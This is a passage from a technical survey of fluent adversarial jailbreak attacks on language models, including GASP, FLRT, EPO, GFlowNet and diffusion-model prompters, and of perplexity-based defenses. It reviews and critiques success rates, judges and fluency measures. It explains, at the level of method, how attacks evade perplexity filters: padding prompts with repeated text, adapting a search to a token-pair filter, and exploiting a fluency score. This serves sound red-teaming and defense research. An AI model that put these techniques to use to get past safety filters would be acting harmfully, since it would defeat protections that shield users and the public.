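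Lee and colleagues found the toxicity and fluency weights hard to balance. With too much weight on toxicity, the prompter tends to exploit errors in the classifier with high-perplexity text, while too much weight on fluency leads it to write natural prompts that have no effect. They therefore added a second stage, which keeps all first-stage prompts that exceed thresholds for both toxicity and likelihood, then fine-tunes the original pretrained model on them. The loss in this stage has no fluency term, so fluency comes from the pretrained model and the filtered examples.

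Lee and colleagues report that the resulting prompts were more diverse and effective than those of other methods and transferred well to other models. But a likelihood term in the reward does not guarantee fluent text. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) added a "fluency stabilizer" to a later version of the method because training could get stuck on gibberish prompts.

### GASP: fluent examples without a fluency term

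GASP (Generative Adversarial Suffix Prompter; Basani and Zhang, 2024) relies much more on examples. Its stated goal is to maximize the probability of a harmful response while keeping the probability that the prompt is natural language above a threshold. The threshold would set a hard minimum for fluency, but none of the training steps computes the probability it applies to.

The prompter first learns to imitate suffixes that another language model wrote for AdvBench requests, then generates new ones. A search selects the most promising suffixes by rating the target model's answers, and further fine-tuning teaches the prompter to prefer them. The rating covers 21 kinds of harmful content in the answer but not the suffix's fluency. The search can choose only among suffixes the prompter has written, so it cannot introduce gibberish.

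On 100 new requests, GASP succeeded more often than AdvPrompter when each had ten tries. With StrongREJECT as judge, GASP reached 84% on Mistral-7B and 31% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 71% and 4% for AdvPrompter. The size of the advantage depends heavily on the judge. For the same ten tries on Llama-2, GASP's success rate was 0% by string matching, 31% by StrongREJECT, and 64% by GASP's own 21-part rating. The 64% figure is the least independent because the search had optimized suffixes for that same rating.

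The advantage was also small or absent on established benchmarks. On HarmBench, GASP's attack success rate with ten tries was 72% on Mistral-7B and 38% on Llama-2, compared with 76% and 39% for AdvPrompter, as judged by GASP's own rating.

In the first of two readability tests, Basani and Zhang asked a language model to rate 100 prompts from each method between 0 and 1 for coherence, fluency, clarity and conciseness. GASP scored 0.94, about the same as two methods in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt, and much higher than GCG and AutoDAN-HGA. These ratings cover qualities that perplexity does not directly measure, so a highly rated prompt could still fail a perplexity filter.

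Basani and Zhang also surveyed 52 people, mainly university students, who saw five prompts from each of four methods without knowing which method wrote which. They report that 79.23% of participants found GASP's prompts the easiest to read and 16.15% chose AdvPrompter's. These percentages do not correspond to whole numbers of people out of 52, but they match 206 and 42 out of 260, so they are probably shares of judgments, five from each participant. The preference is clear for these prompts, but five prompts are a small sample of what each method can write. Participants were also choosing between methods, so the result does not show how natural GASP's prompts seemed on their own.

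### Telling the sources of fluency apart

All four systems start from pretrained language models and use some kind of successful example. Only GASP trains without an explicit fluency term.

| System | Explicit fluency term | Source of the training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues | KL penalty towards the starting model | The prompter's own successful questions |
| AdvPrompter | Likelihood under a fixed base model | Suffixes from the alternating search |
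| GFlowNet red teaming | Likelihood in the reward, then a threshold | Filtered prompts from the first stage |
| GASP | None in the training losses | Another language model, then the prompter's own suffixes |

GASP's ratings suggest that a prompter can keep its prompts readable without an explicit fluency term if it starts from a fluent model and learns from fluent examples. The ratings do not show how much each contributes. Basani and Zhang found that attacks succeeded less often when they removed parts of the system, including the search and the final fine-tuning. They also credit the final fine-tuning with improving coherence, but their main comparisons measure attack success.

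Perez and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the explicit term, because they varied the weight of the KL penalty while keeping the same starting model. They measured how this affected diversity and offensive replies, but not readability.

Paulus and colleagues also tested the starting model, plain Llama-2-7B, by having it write suffixes for Vicuna-7B without further training. Its success also rose with the number of tries, which suggests that some varied, natural continuations work by chance. The paper has no run without the fluency term. Such a run, with the same starting model and search, would show whether AdvPrompter needs the term to produce fluent suffixes. It would have to measure perplexity as well as success, preferably using a model not involved in training to compute perplexity.

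### Diffusion language models: fluency from pretraining

More recent work leaves out both the explicit term and the attack examples. Most language models predict text from left to right, whereas a diffusion language model refines all positions of a text over several rounds, so it can also fill in text that comes before a given passage. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) uses this ability to generate prompts for a given response. In principle, the goal is the prompt with the highest expected harmfulness score for the target model's answer. In place of a search for it, the method draws prompts according to

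p(prompt | wanted response)

as a pretrained diffusion model estimates it. The expression contains neither the target model nor a weighted fluency term. Prompts that rarely occur in human text should be improbable under such a model, so pretraining itself favors fluent ones.

The paper reports success on all 100 JailbreakBench requests for Phi-4-Mini, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. On three versions of Llama-3-8B with extra training against attacks, the success rates were 98%, 100% and 88%, while GCG reached 20%, 8% and 1%. On GPT-5, at its lowest reasoning setting and with 100 prompts per request, the success rate was 53%, versus 4% for GCG suffixes transferred from a Llama model.

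For the open models, the method generated 2,000 prompts per request, and a request counted as a success if the StrongREJECT judge rated any answer harmful. This makes the result sensitive to errors by the judge. If the judge wrongly rated one in 1,000 harmless answers as harmful, and its errors were independent, 86% of requests would have at least one false success. Such errors probably do not explain the whole result, because a method that tries many random misspellings and changes of letter case had success rates of only 6% and 2% on two of the specially trained models under the same judge.

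The generated prompts had perplexities similar to those of ordinary user prompts and the original JailbreakBench requests. These perplexities are better evidence of fluency than AdvPrompter's because they were measured with the target models, which played no part in generating the prompts. They also show that a fluent attack needs no explicit fluency term when the generator has learned from enough ordinary text.

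The paper also compares three diffusion models with different amounts of pretraining. Against the specially trained targets, the more text the generator had learned from, the more often its attacks succeeded. The largest training set was about nine times the size of the second and 34 times that of the smallest. The model with the least data had also first learned to predict text from left to right, which the paper gives as a second reason for its weaker results, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining. Diffusion models further trained to follow instructions performed poorly as prompt generators. The paper therefore suggests that developers release only these versions, which would make this kind of attack harder without any filter on the prompts.

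## How optimizers exploit a fluency score, 2024

The AutoDAN, COLD-Attack and AdvPrompter papers rely largely on low perplexity to show that their prompts are readable. But a search that minimizes perplexity can produce predictable text that no person would write. Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *FLRT* (fluent student-teacher redteaming), describe this happening in their own attack and introduce two corrections. Their headline result, 96% success against Llama-2-7B-Chat at a perplexity of 33, comes from a run that used neither correction.

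### Predictable text and natural text

Perplexity can be high for text that people read without difficulty, so *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) warns against using it to judge whether a reader would notice an attack. In the paper's example, GPT-2 gives "This film is good" a perplexity of 137 and "This film is goodd" a perplexity of 1,045, though the meaning is still obvious. "This film is bad" scores only 237 despite meaning the opposite.

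The opposite error, low perplexity for text that reads badly, matters more for a search that minimizes perplexity. Repetition is the simplest case, because a language model assigns a high probability to a token that has just appeared several times in a row. Suppose a text consists of the word "soup" 20 times, and the scoring model gives the first one a probability of 0.001, the second 0.1, the third 0.6 and each later one 0.95. The text then has a perplexity of about 1.7, below the 10 assumed for ordinary prose in earlier examples.

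Repetition can also hide an improbable passage. If a prompt contains 20 tokens of gibberish with a perplexity of 1,100 and 60 repeated tokens with a probability of 0.95 each, its overall perplexity is about 6.

The problem also appears in non-adversarial text. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) scored 50-character snippets with a small model, Pythia-70M, and the two human-written snippets with the lowest perplexity were rows of underscores. A stronger scoring model may not help. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) used Llama-3.1-8B to score text from a weaker model and found that perplexity did not match coherence, probably because much of the text was highly repetitive. A sound measure would give a text a higher perplexity after part of it was pointlessly repeated, as *Perplexity from PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating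 Text Quality* (2022) expects.

### FLRT's fluency term

FLRT combines ideas from GCG and BEAST. At each step, it tries 16 edits to a prompt, each inserting, deleting or replacing one token, and computes the objective for each result. It draws new tokens from a language model's predictions, so the edits already favor likely text. The optimized text can come before the request as well as after it. The attack loss covers the first few tokens of the answer and then favors prompts that make the target model match a copy of itself that Thompson and Sklar fine-tuned to comply.

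The fluency term is the average negative log-probability, or cross-entropy, of the user's whole message:

fluency term = −(1/M) × Σ log p(token | system prompt and all earlier tokens)

M is the number of tokens in the message, including the request. When the target model is also the scoring model, the term is the logarithm of self-perplexity.

The paper omits the minus sign from the fluency term, so minimizing the objective as printed would favor improbable text. The error is only in the notation, since the paper calls the term a cross-entropy and reports that it lowered perplexity. The printed attack loss also lacks its minus sign.

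Adding the fluency term often led the search to repeat a token dozens of times or to find nonsense that the target model rated as likely. One published prompt shows both faults and has a perplexity of 17.6, measured with Llama-2-7B.

Thompson and Sklar call this over-optimization. A model's probabilities are most reliable for text like its training data, but the search tries thousands of strange texts and keeps those with the best scores, including texts to which the model assigns too high a probability. The fluency term has no threshold at which a prompt counts as natural enough, so repeated text with a perplexity of 2 always scores better than good prose with a perplexity of 20.

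### Averaging over several models

The first correction is to average the fluency term across two or three models. Thompson and Sklar expected that the models would rarely all assign high probability to the same nonsense.

Suppose the target model gives a nonsensical prompt an average loss of 2.9 per token (a perplexity of 18) and a readable one a loss of 3.2 (a perplexity of 25). The nonsensical prompt then gets the better fluency score. If a second model gives the nonsensical prompt a loss of 8 and the readable one a loss of 3.2, averaging the two models' losses gives 5.45 for the nonsensical prompt and 3.2 for the readable one, so the readable prompt now scores much better.

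Averaging fluency scores across several models helps only to the extent that their errors differ. Language models generally assign a high probability to a repeated token continuing, so averaging does little against repetition. It also slows each step, because every model has to score every candidate. For some attacks on Llama-2, Thompson and Sklar added Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, and Pythia-410M, which is much smaller than the target.

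### The repetition penalty

The second correction counts how often each token occurs in the message:

repetition penalty = (C_rep / M) × Σ (count − 1)^1.5

The sum runs over the different tokens in the message, and C_rep sets the strength. A token that occurs once costs nothing, and each further occurrence costs more than the one before:

| Occurrence | (count − 1)^1.5 | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
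| First | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 2.83 | 1.83 |
| Fourth | 5.20 | 2.37 |

To set the strength, Thompson and Sklar considered a swap that adds one repetition but makes the message more likely. If the swap reduces the summed negative log-probability by ΔX, it improves the weighted fluency term by C_XE × ΔX / M, where C_XE is the fluency weight. The added repetition costs at least C_rep / M. The penalty therefore blocks the swap if

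C_rep ≥ C_XE × ΔX

The length M cancels out, so the same setting works for short and long prompts. They usually set ΔX = 1.8, which makes C_rep 1.8 times the fluency weight, but do not explain why.

Reducing the total loss by 1.8 makes the whole message about six times as likely. A swap that introduces a second occurrence of a token must achieve at least this reduction to offset the repetition penalty. For a third occurrence, the message must become 27 times as likely, and for a fourth, 71 times. In prose with an average loss of 3 per token, replacing a typical word with an almost certain repetition reduces the loss by about 3, ignoring the effect on later tokens. This exceeds the penalty of 1.8 for a second occurrence but not the penalty of 3.3 for a third.

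The penalty also applies to ordinary English. If "the" occurs 12 times in a 250-token message, the penalty is as large as that for a 30% increase in the perplexity of the whole message. Thompson and Sklar acknowledge that the penalty is too large for common words and suggest correcting for how often each token normally occurs.

The repetition penalty is also easy to evade because it counts only identical tokens. A prompt that lists "soup", "broth", "stew" and "stock" incurs no penalty. FLRT's universal prompt, which Thompson and Sklar optimized with the penalty, contains long strings of near-synonyms and loosely related phrases.

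### Patches of language and the starting text

Neither correction makes the whole prompt coherent. When Thompson and Sklar started from a long string of random tokens, they got a single prompt with patches of English, French and Japanese. They compare this to crystallization, where separate crystals form in different places and grow until they meet. They saw similar patches of different subject matter.

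The patches arise because the search changes one token at a time. Next to a French word, the most likely word is usually also French, so a French patch tends to grow. Once it has formed, single-token changes can rarely translate it, just as they can rarely take GCG from "New York" to "Los Angeles".

Patches barely affect average perplexity, because only the tokens at the boundaries are surprising. If 195 tokens have an average loss of 3 and five boundary tokens have a loss of 10, the perplexity is 24, compared with 20 without the boundary tokens. Thompson and Sklar accept such text if low perplexity is the only goal.

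They avoided the patches by starting from an empty string or a single token, so that everything added later had the same short beginning as context. Starting from coherent text also worked. In one example, they started from a well-known handwritten role-play jailbreak, and the optimized version stayed in English and kept the character, though many of its sentences no longer made sense. Other starting texts included a sorting program and lines from *Hamlet*. GCG's usual row of exclamation marks performed poorly in their search. The paper gives no success rates for comparing starting texts, but it recommends that authors always report their starting text.

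The prompts may still lack a coherent subject. One published prompt, optimized from scratch with both corrections and a fairly high fluency weight of 0.9, contains a digression about T-shirt printing before the request. Its perplexity is 86, well above the average of 33 in the run without corrections.

### Results on Llama-2

Thompson and Sklar compared FLRT with earlier methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which they recommend for such comparisons because it is open and strongly trained to refuse. One of these methods is new here. *ASETF* (2024) optimizes a suffix as embeddings and uses a translation model to turn them into fluent text. Their table for attacks on single AdvBench requests gives these figures:

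| Method | Attack success rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 56% | over 100,000 |
| AutoDAN | 31% | 769 |
| BEAST | 12% | "low" |
| AdvPrompter | 23% | 87 |
| ASETF | 37% | 33 |
| COLD-Attack | 67% | 27 |
| FLRT | 96% | 33 |

FLRT appears to be far stronger than the other methods and almost as fluent as the best of them. However, the 96% run computed its fluency term with Llama-2 alone and had no repetition penalty, and Thompson and Sklar write that its prompts often repeat tokens. They nonetheless cite this run in their introduction as an example of prompts that look human-written. The search minimized perplexity under the same model that gave the reported score of 33, so that score is weak evidence of readability. The paper has no run on these requests with the corrections, so it does not show how much they lower the success rate.

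The same settings gave very different perplexities on other targets. FLRT succeeded on 99% of requests to Vicuna-7B with a perplexity of 13, 93% to Llama-3-8B with a perplexity of 33, and 95% to Phi-3-mini with a perplexity of 287. A fluency weight is therefore a poor predictor of how fluent the prompts will be, even within one method.

Two of the other rows appear to contain errors. The AdvPrompter row combines the success rate of one version of the method with the perplexity of another. The 23% success rate is for a version first trained on suffixes for Vicuna-13B, and Paulus and colleagues report a perplexity of 159 for that version. The perplexity of 87 is for the plain version, which succeeded on only 8% of the same requests. Both success rates are for training requests, and on new requests they were 12.5% and 1%. In the ASETF row, 37% appears to be the success rate after ChatGPT paraphrased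 the prompts as a defense. The perplexity of 33 belongs with the rate before paraphrasing, which was 74%.

The rows also come from papers that used different judges. AdvPrompter used string matching to identify successes. COLD-Attack used GPT-4 to pick the most harmful of eight answers for each request, then to judge whether that answer was a success. FLRT used GPT-4o to rate each answer from 0 to 1 and counted only ratings above 0.8 as successes. BEAST's 12% also comes from a test that allowed only two minutes per request.

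The scoring models and the scored text also differ. Guo, Yu and colleagues used Vicuna-7B to compute COLD-Attack's perplexity. Paulus and colleagues used the Llama-2 base model and scored only the suffix, while FLRT's figure covers the whole message. COLD-Attack's suffixes had 20 tokens, while most of FLRT's other experiments used prompts of at least 100. Thompson and Sklar found that longer prompts reached a better combined objective, so length may explain part of FLRT's lead.

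These choices can change the figures for a method more than the differences between methods in the table. Two of the papers behind the table also ran GCG and AutoDAN on Llama-2-7B-Chat themselves:

| Method | FLRT's table | AdvPrompter paper | COLD-Attack paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 56% at over 100,000 | 24% at 97,000 | 68% at 5,740 |
| AutoDAN | 31% at 769 | 21% at 429 | 68% at 152 |

FLRT's 96% is higher than every other rate in either table, including the corrected 74% for ASETF. Thompson and Sklar always took the model's most probable next token when generating answers, so the rate does not depend on picking the best of several samples. FLRT is probably the strongest of these attacks on Llama-2, but the table does not show by how much. It also does not show that FLRT's prompts are about as readable as those of ASETF or COLD-Attack.

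### One prompt for many requests

Thompson and Sklar did use both corrections when they optimized a single prompt to work on many requests. The search ran for 15 hours on one GPU, with ten training requests and three target models, which also served as the scoring models. The table shows how the finished prompt performed on new AdvBench requests.

| Model | Part of the search | Attack success rate | Perplexity |
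|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | yes | 90% | 124 |
| Phi-3-mini | yes | 88% | 123 |
| Vicuna-7B | yes | 90% | 106 |
| Llama-3-8B | no | 3% | 242 |
| GPT-3.5 | no | 69% | not measured |
| Three GPT-4 models | no | 12% to 15% | not measured |

This result shows better than the 96% run did that a prompt can be effective without relying on repeated tokens. The average perplexity on the three target models is 118, more than three times as high as in that run, even though the corrections are supposed to make text more natural. Much of the increase may come from the harder task of finding one prompt that works for many requests and three models.

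The universal prompt hardly worked on Llama-3-8B, although prompts optimized directly against that model succeeded on 93% of requests. It seems to have depended on features that the three target models shared and Llama-3 lacked. Its perplexity was also about twice as high on Llama-3, the only scoring model not used in the search. The search may have partly adapted the text to its own scoring models, but Llama-3 also splits text into different tokens, which can change the perplexity.

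The prompt has a long, rambling passage before the request and a short set of formatting instructions after it. When Thompson and Sklar tested the parts separately on Llama-2, removing the passage cut the success rate from 90% to 43%, while removing the instructions cut it to 1%. They say they do not know what to make of the passage. Because it makes up most of the prompt, it largely determines the average perplexity, and they do not report a separate score for the instructions, which matter more to the attack's success.

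### How to measure fluency

Thompson and Sklar recommend scoring the whole prompt, because a suffix can read well by itself but not fit the request before it. However, a whole-prompt score can hide a short improbable stretch, as may happen with the universal prompt, so a careful report would give windowed perplexity too. The starting point of the scored text also matters. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* reports that Pythia-70M gave lower perplexity to snippets that began with a complete word or at the start of a sentence.

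Another check is whether retokenization changes the prompt. Many attacks work directly with tokens, but users of a hosted model can only send text, which the service then splits into tokens. If a search has found the two tokens "len" and "til", the service will receive "lentil" and may turn it into a single token. The model then receives a different prompt from the one the search tested, with a different attack loss and perplexity.

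Splitting generated text into tokens again changes the tokens often enough to affect results. *Look It Up* (2026) cites measurements for Llama-2-7B in which fewer than 0.3% of tokens change, but 33.6% of 200-token texts contain at least one change. The model had generated these texts normally, and a search that tries unusual combinations of tokens could produce more changes.

The check has to cover the complete prompt. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which presents a toolbox for testing attacks, found that earlier programs retokenized only the suffix and so missed tokens that merge where the suffix meets the surrounding text. If a request ends in "soup" and the suffix starts with "s", the service may merge them into "soups". Thompson and Sklar avoided the problem by storing the prompt as text throughout the search, which they had to do anyway because their models use different tokenizers. They also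 recommend banning special tokens, such as those that mark the start or end of a text, because a service would probably filter them out.

The scoring model should be one that the search did not use. According to Yi and colleagues, attack papers typically compute perplexity with the target model, while defense papers more often use one fixed model for all prompts. The target model is the least informative choice for an attack that has minimized self-perplexity. An advantage of the token-pair model of Boreiko and colleagues is that it assigns the tenth "soup" in a row no higher probability than the second. However, it can detect a change of language or subject halfway through a prompt only at the boundary.

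Perplexity depends on the average loss per token, so a second scoring model can give a different score just because it splits the text differently. Suppose two models assign a phrase the same probability, with a total loss of 12. The phrase has a perplexity of 20 if the model splits it into four tokens, but 4.5 if the model splits it into eight. Comparisons between attacks should therefore use the same tokenizer.

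*Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* (2026) follows several of these rules. It scores prompts with both the target model and a separate reference model, Llama-3.1-8B, and adjusts its comparisons for prompt length. To interpret the scores, it compares them with thresholds that would flag 1% or 5% of 735 real user prompts. Under both models, prompts written with the help of a diffusion model scored far closer to natural text than prompts from a random method.

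Even these prompts had noticeable faults, including invented product names, a misused term and an unfinished sentence. Finding such faults requires ratings by people or by a language model not used in the search. Thompson and Sklar call such ratings the gold standard but considered them too expensive to use in the objective. With 16 candidates in each of 1,400 steps, a single prompt would need about 22,000 ratings. Rating only the finished prompts would require just 520 ratings for the whole AdvBench test, one per prompt, but the FLRT paper reports none. The raters should also see ordinary user prompts mixed in with the attacks, since comparing attacks with each other only shows which reads best.

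## What fluency costs an attack under a common limit, 2024 to 2025

FLRT combined a high success rate with low perplexity, which might suggest that requiring fluency barely weakens an attack, while the 2023 test in which Jain and colleagues added a perplexity penalty to GCG suggests the opposite. Neither result measures the effect of fluency, because the two used different searches, target models and judges. To measure it, researchers have to hold the rest of the attack fixed and change only how fluent the prompt must be.

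### Why separate success rates cannot show the cost

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate comparable quantities, and each must measure its quantity accurately. For a violation of the first condition, the paper uses the example of a medical study that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Comparing one attack's best-of-eight rate with another's single-try rate is much the same mistake. A judge that often misclassifies answers violates the second condition.

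Even when one team runs both attacks on the same requests, the judge can decide which looks stronger. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran GCG and AutoDAN-HGA on 50 AdvBench requests. These are their success rates on Vicuna-7B:

| Judge | Request alone | GCG | AutoDAN-HGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 30% | 90% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 4% | 36% | 4% |
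| Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT's instructions | 24% | 34% | 64% |

The fluent attack's success rate was 32 percentage points lower than GCG's according to the classifier, but 30 points higher according to Qwen3-30B. On Llama-2-7B, GCG was ahead under all three judges. A perfect judge would settle which attack is stronger, but it wouldn't isolate the effect of fluency, because the two attacks also differ in starting text, prompt length and search method.

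### Trade-off curves

A better approach is to keep the search method fixed, vary the fluency weight, and record how strong the attack is at each level of perplexity. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) ran separate searches with four weights between 0.01 and 1, looking for prompts that have the same effect as a given ordinary prompt. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) covered a range of weights in a single search.

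They wanted to find out what individual parts of a language model respond to. Their method, EPO (evolutionary prompt optimization), looks for prompts that strongly activate a chosen neuron or make a chosen token the most likely continuation. It maximizes:

EPO objective = feature strength − λ × average negative log-probability per prompt token

The best weight varies from one feature to another, so EPO uses eight at once, from 0.1 to 10. It keeps one prompt for each weight and repeats three steps:

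1. It makes 32 variants of each prompt, each with one token replaced by another from a gradient-based shortlist.
2. It computes the feature strength and perplexity of all 256 variants.
3. For each weight, it keeps the variant with the best combined score, whichever prompt that variant came from.

The best prompts form a trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier, on which no prompt is better than another in both strength and fluency. GCG corresponds to EPO with a single prompt and a fluency weight of zero.

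One test searched for prompts that would make "dog" the next token, rejecting any prompt that contained those letters. Feature strength was the difference in log-probability between "dog" and the most likely other token. The last column converts this difference to a probability ratio.

| Perplexity | Feature strength | Probability of "dog" relative to its strongest rival |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | −1.58 | 0.2 |
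| 91 | 0.97 | 2.6 |
| 94 | 1.13 | 3.1 |
| 208 | 3.24 | 26 |
| 341 | 3.59 | 36 |
| 6,718 | 4.57 | 97 |
| 18,840 | 4.62 | 101 |

This table shows how much a given perplexity limit weakens the attack. With a limit of 100, the search can make "dog" 3.1 times as likely as its rival. The ratio rises to 36 with a limit of 400 and to 101 with no limit. Ordinary 12-token passages had an average log-perplexity of 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1, so a perplexity of 365 is two standard deviations above average on the log scale. The search could therefore achieve much of the effect at perplexities within the range of ordinary text, although the prompt with a perplexity of 208, "canine not running is shown by 1. >The", is not good English.

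A curve from a single run can overstate how much fluency weakens an attack, because the search may miss better prompts. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on one neuron with different random starting prompts. Among prompts with a perplexity below about 150, the strongest activation ranged from 0 in the worst run to 8.6 in the best. A researcher who saw only the worst run might have concluded that fluent prompts could not activate the neuron.

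They also compared EPO with a scan of 100 million tokens of ordinary text, looking for examples that pushed the model's internal state in randomly chosen directions. EPO found much stronger examples without a perplexity limit, but with a limit of about 400, the scan did slightly better. On this task, EPO beat ordinary text only when it could use text that people would rarely write.

These curves come from making one token likely on Pythia-12B, which is easier than getting a safety-trained model to comply with a request. FLRT extends EPO to jailbreaks. *ADAPT* (2026) describes another extension of EPO, which keeps the tokens that matter most for the target and has a diffusion language model rewrite the text around them. Both extensions change the search, so each could produce a different trade-off curve.

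### The Purple Problem and a lower threshold

*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* forbids only the word "purple", which avoids disagreement between judges. Its test questions are likely to elicit the word, such as what color red and blue make. Three chat models trained to avoid the word did so on every ordinary test question. With GCG suffixes added, they avoided it at most 3.5% of the time.

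A filter on whole-prompt perplexity blocked all of these suffixes. The adaptive attack left the suffix in place and put five copies of a bland paragraph about a trip to the grocery store in front of the prompt. Almost every attack prompt then had a lower perplexity than any natural prompt, and the attack usually still worked. With the defense in place, a version of Llama-7B avoided "purple" in 0% of cases, Vicuna-7B in 6.7% and Llama-2-7B-Chat in 24.2%. Zhou and colleagues had shown that added text can lower a prompt's perplexity, but they had not shown whether the attack would still work.

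Repetition makes this kind of padding very effective. Suppose a 15-token question has an average loss of 4 per token (a perplexity of 55) and a 100-token suffix has an average loss of 9. The padding paragraph has 60 tokens, with an average loss of 2.5 the first time it appears and 0.1 in each later copy.

| Copies of the paragraph | Perplexity of the whole prompt |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4,200 |
| 1 | 570 |
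| 2 | 115 |
| 3 | 45 |
| 5 | 15 |

The paper concludes that no classifier based on perplexity or length could correctly defend against the attack. Its results don't support this for the prompts it tested. If almost every attack has lower perplexity than every natural prompt, a filter with a second, lower perplexity threshold would catch almost all the attacks. The attack prompts were also much longer than the questions, so length alone would probably have separated the two.

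An attacker who knows about the lower threshold can avoid it by adding less text. In the example, three copies give a perplexity of 45, close to that of the question alone. A lower threshold would therefore mainly catch attackers who add too much padding or whose optimizer produces repetitive text. It would also flag some legitimate prompts, such as forms, tables and text a user has pasted twice. Length is also a poor criterion on a real service because many ordinary prompts are long.

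The Purple Problem shows that a limit on average perplexity does little to hinder an attack. The paper did not test windowed perplexity, which padding should barely affect, so it does not show how much an attack would be hindered by a limit that every part of the prompt must meet.

### A limit based on pairs of tokens

Boreiko and colleagues tested such a limit, in work presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. Their scoring model counts token pairs in 1 trillion tokens of web pages, books, forum posts, scientific papers and code:

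p(token | previous token) = count of the pair / count of the previous token

Each pair's count starts at one, so a pair missing from the collection has a very small probability instead of zero. An 8-token window contains seven pairs, and its perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of their probabilities.

Suppose each ordinary pair has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a pair missing from the collection has a probability of 1 in a billion. A window with one missing pair then has a perplexity of about 7,200, and a window with two has about 52,000. The threshold is 38,276, so in this example the filter allows one missing pair per window but not two. This threshold is loose, since a model that gave each of the 32,000 tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary the same probability would give every text a perplexity of 32,000, which is below the limit.

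Longer token sequences worked less well than pairs. Many natural sequences of three or more tokens never occur even in a collection this large, so the threshold has to be higher to let them pass, which also lets more gibberish through. Among windows of 2, 4, 8 and 16 tokens, the 8-token window best separated ordinary text from 95 GCG suffixes.

The paper gives the threshold's "true positive rate" (TPR) as 99.9%. It treats natural text as the positive class, so this is the share of natural text that the filter admits. The filter rejects the other 0.1%, which is usually called the false positive rate.

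Boreiko and colleagues chose the threshold on 10 million single windows, but a prompt fails if any of its windows exceeds the limit, so the false positive rate could be higher for whole prompts. They checked this on about 27,600 ordinary instructions and again found that 99.9% passed. Those instructions averaged only 30 tokens, though. The check does not cover documents of several thousand tokens, which have far more windows that could exceed the limit.

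### Five attacks adapted to the same filter

The comparison covers GCG, AutoDAN-HGA, BEAST, PRS and PAIR. PRS places the request and a 25-token suffix inside a ready-made template, then changes suffix tokens at random and keeps changes that make the wanted opening more likely. In PAIR, a language model rewrites the request repeatedly, using the target model's earlier answers as feedback.

Boreiko and colleagues adapted all five by rejecting candidates that fail the filter:

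- GCG shortlists only token swaps that pass.
- PRS accepts a change only if the prompt passes and the attack loss falls. It draws new tokens from the 100,000 most common pairs. If the starting text fails, it first changes the failing parts at random until they pass.
- AutoDAN-HGA discards failing candidates after each round of recombination and rewriting.
- BEAST discards failing continuations and draws new ones.
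- PAIR asks for another rewrite if the first one fails.

None of these objectives contains the perplexity of the pair model. Perplexity only determines which candidates the search may keep.

The test used 300 HarmBench requests and ten models of 1 to 13 billion parameters. All models received Llama-2's safety-oriented system prompt, and the HarmBench classifier labeled the answers. The table gives average success rates over the ten models.

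| Attack | No filter | Filter, attack not adapted | Filter, attack adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN-HGA | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |

(The paper prints 9% as the average for unadapted GCG under the filter, but that is the sum of the ten rates expressed as fractions, 0.09. Their average is about 1%.)

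After adaptation, PRS is again by far the strongest attack. Before adaptation, as the middle column shows, the filter stops it completely, which makes the fluent attacks look like the greater threat. The filter has less effect on the three attacks designed to produce fluent text, but their success rates without it were only 10% to 22%.

PRS's average loss of seven points comes mostly from three models. Success fell from 82% to 63% on Llama-2-7B, from 95% to 80% on Llama-3-8B and from 95% to 81% on the smallest Llama 3.2 model. On the other seven models it fell by at most five points. An analysis of the token pairs may explain part of this difference. Unadapted PRS relied heavily on pairs missing from the text collection when attacking Llama-2-7B, but it already used more common pairs against Llama-3.1-8B, where adaptation lowered success by only one point.

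GCG outperformed the fluent methods on average, but not on every model. After adaptation, it beat AutoDAN-HGA on six models and lost on four, including Gemma-2-2B, where GCG succeeded on 30% of requests and AutoDAN-HGA on 50%. GCG's advantage was largest on the Llama-2 models, where AutoDAN-HGA succeeded on at most 1% of requests.

The gap between PRS and GCG also partly reflects how the two attacks worked. PRS had a ready-made template and up to 100,000 steps, while GCG had 500 steps and added only a suffix. The judge also checked PRS prompts from up to ten points in the search, so it had several chances to succeed. These advantages matter less when comparing PRS with and without the filter.

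### The adapted suffixes are still gibberish

A suffix can pass this filter and still be unreadable. On Llama-2-7B, adaptation reduced the median pair perplexity of PRS suffixes from about 12 million to 36,045, just below the limit of 38,276. The published example consists mostly of common English words in an order that makes no sense. Measured with Llama-2-7B itself, the median windowed perplexity fell from about 784,000 to 56,000, still extremely high.

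The seven-point loss therefore comes from avoiding rare token pairs. Requiring readable text could cause a larger loss, because the text must also make sense over longer stretches, which a pair model cannot measure.

Boreiko and colleagues report that pair perplexity is generally higher than Llama-2's perplexity for the same text, but they exclude attacks adapted only to the pair model. For the adapted suffixes, the order is reversed, with a pair perplexity of 36,000 and a Llama-2 perplexity of 56,000. When a search optimizes against only one of two scores, a relationship between them that holds for ordinary text can fail.

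### Why a hard limit can work where a penalty failed

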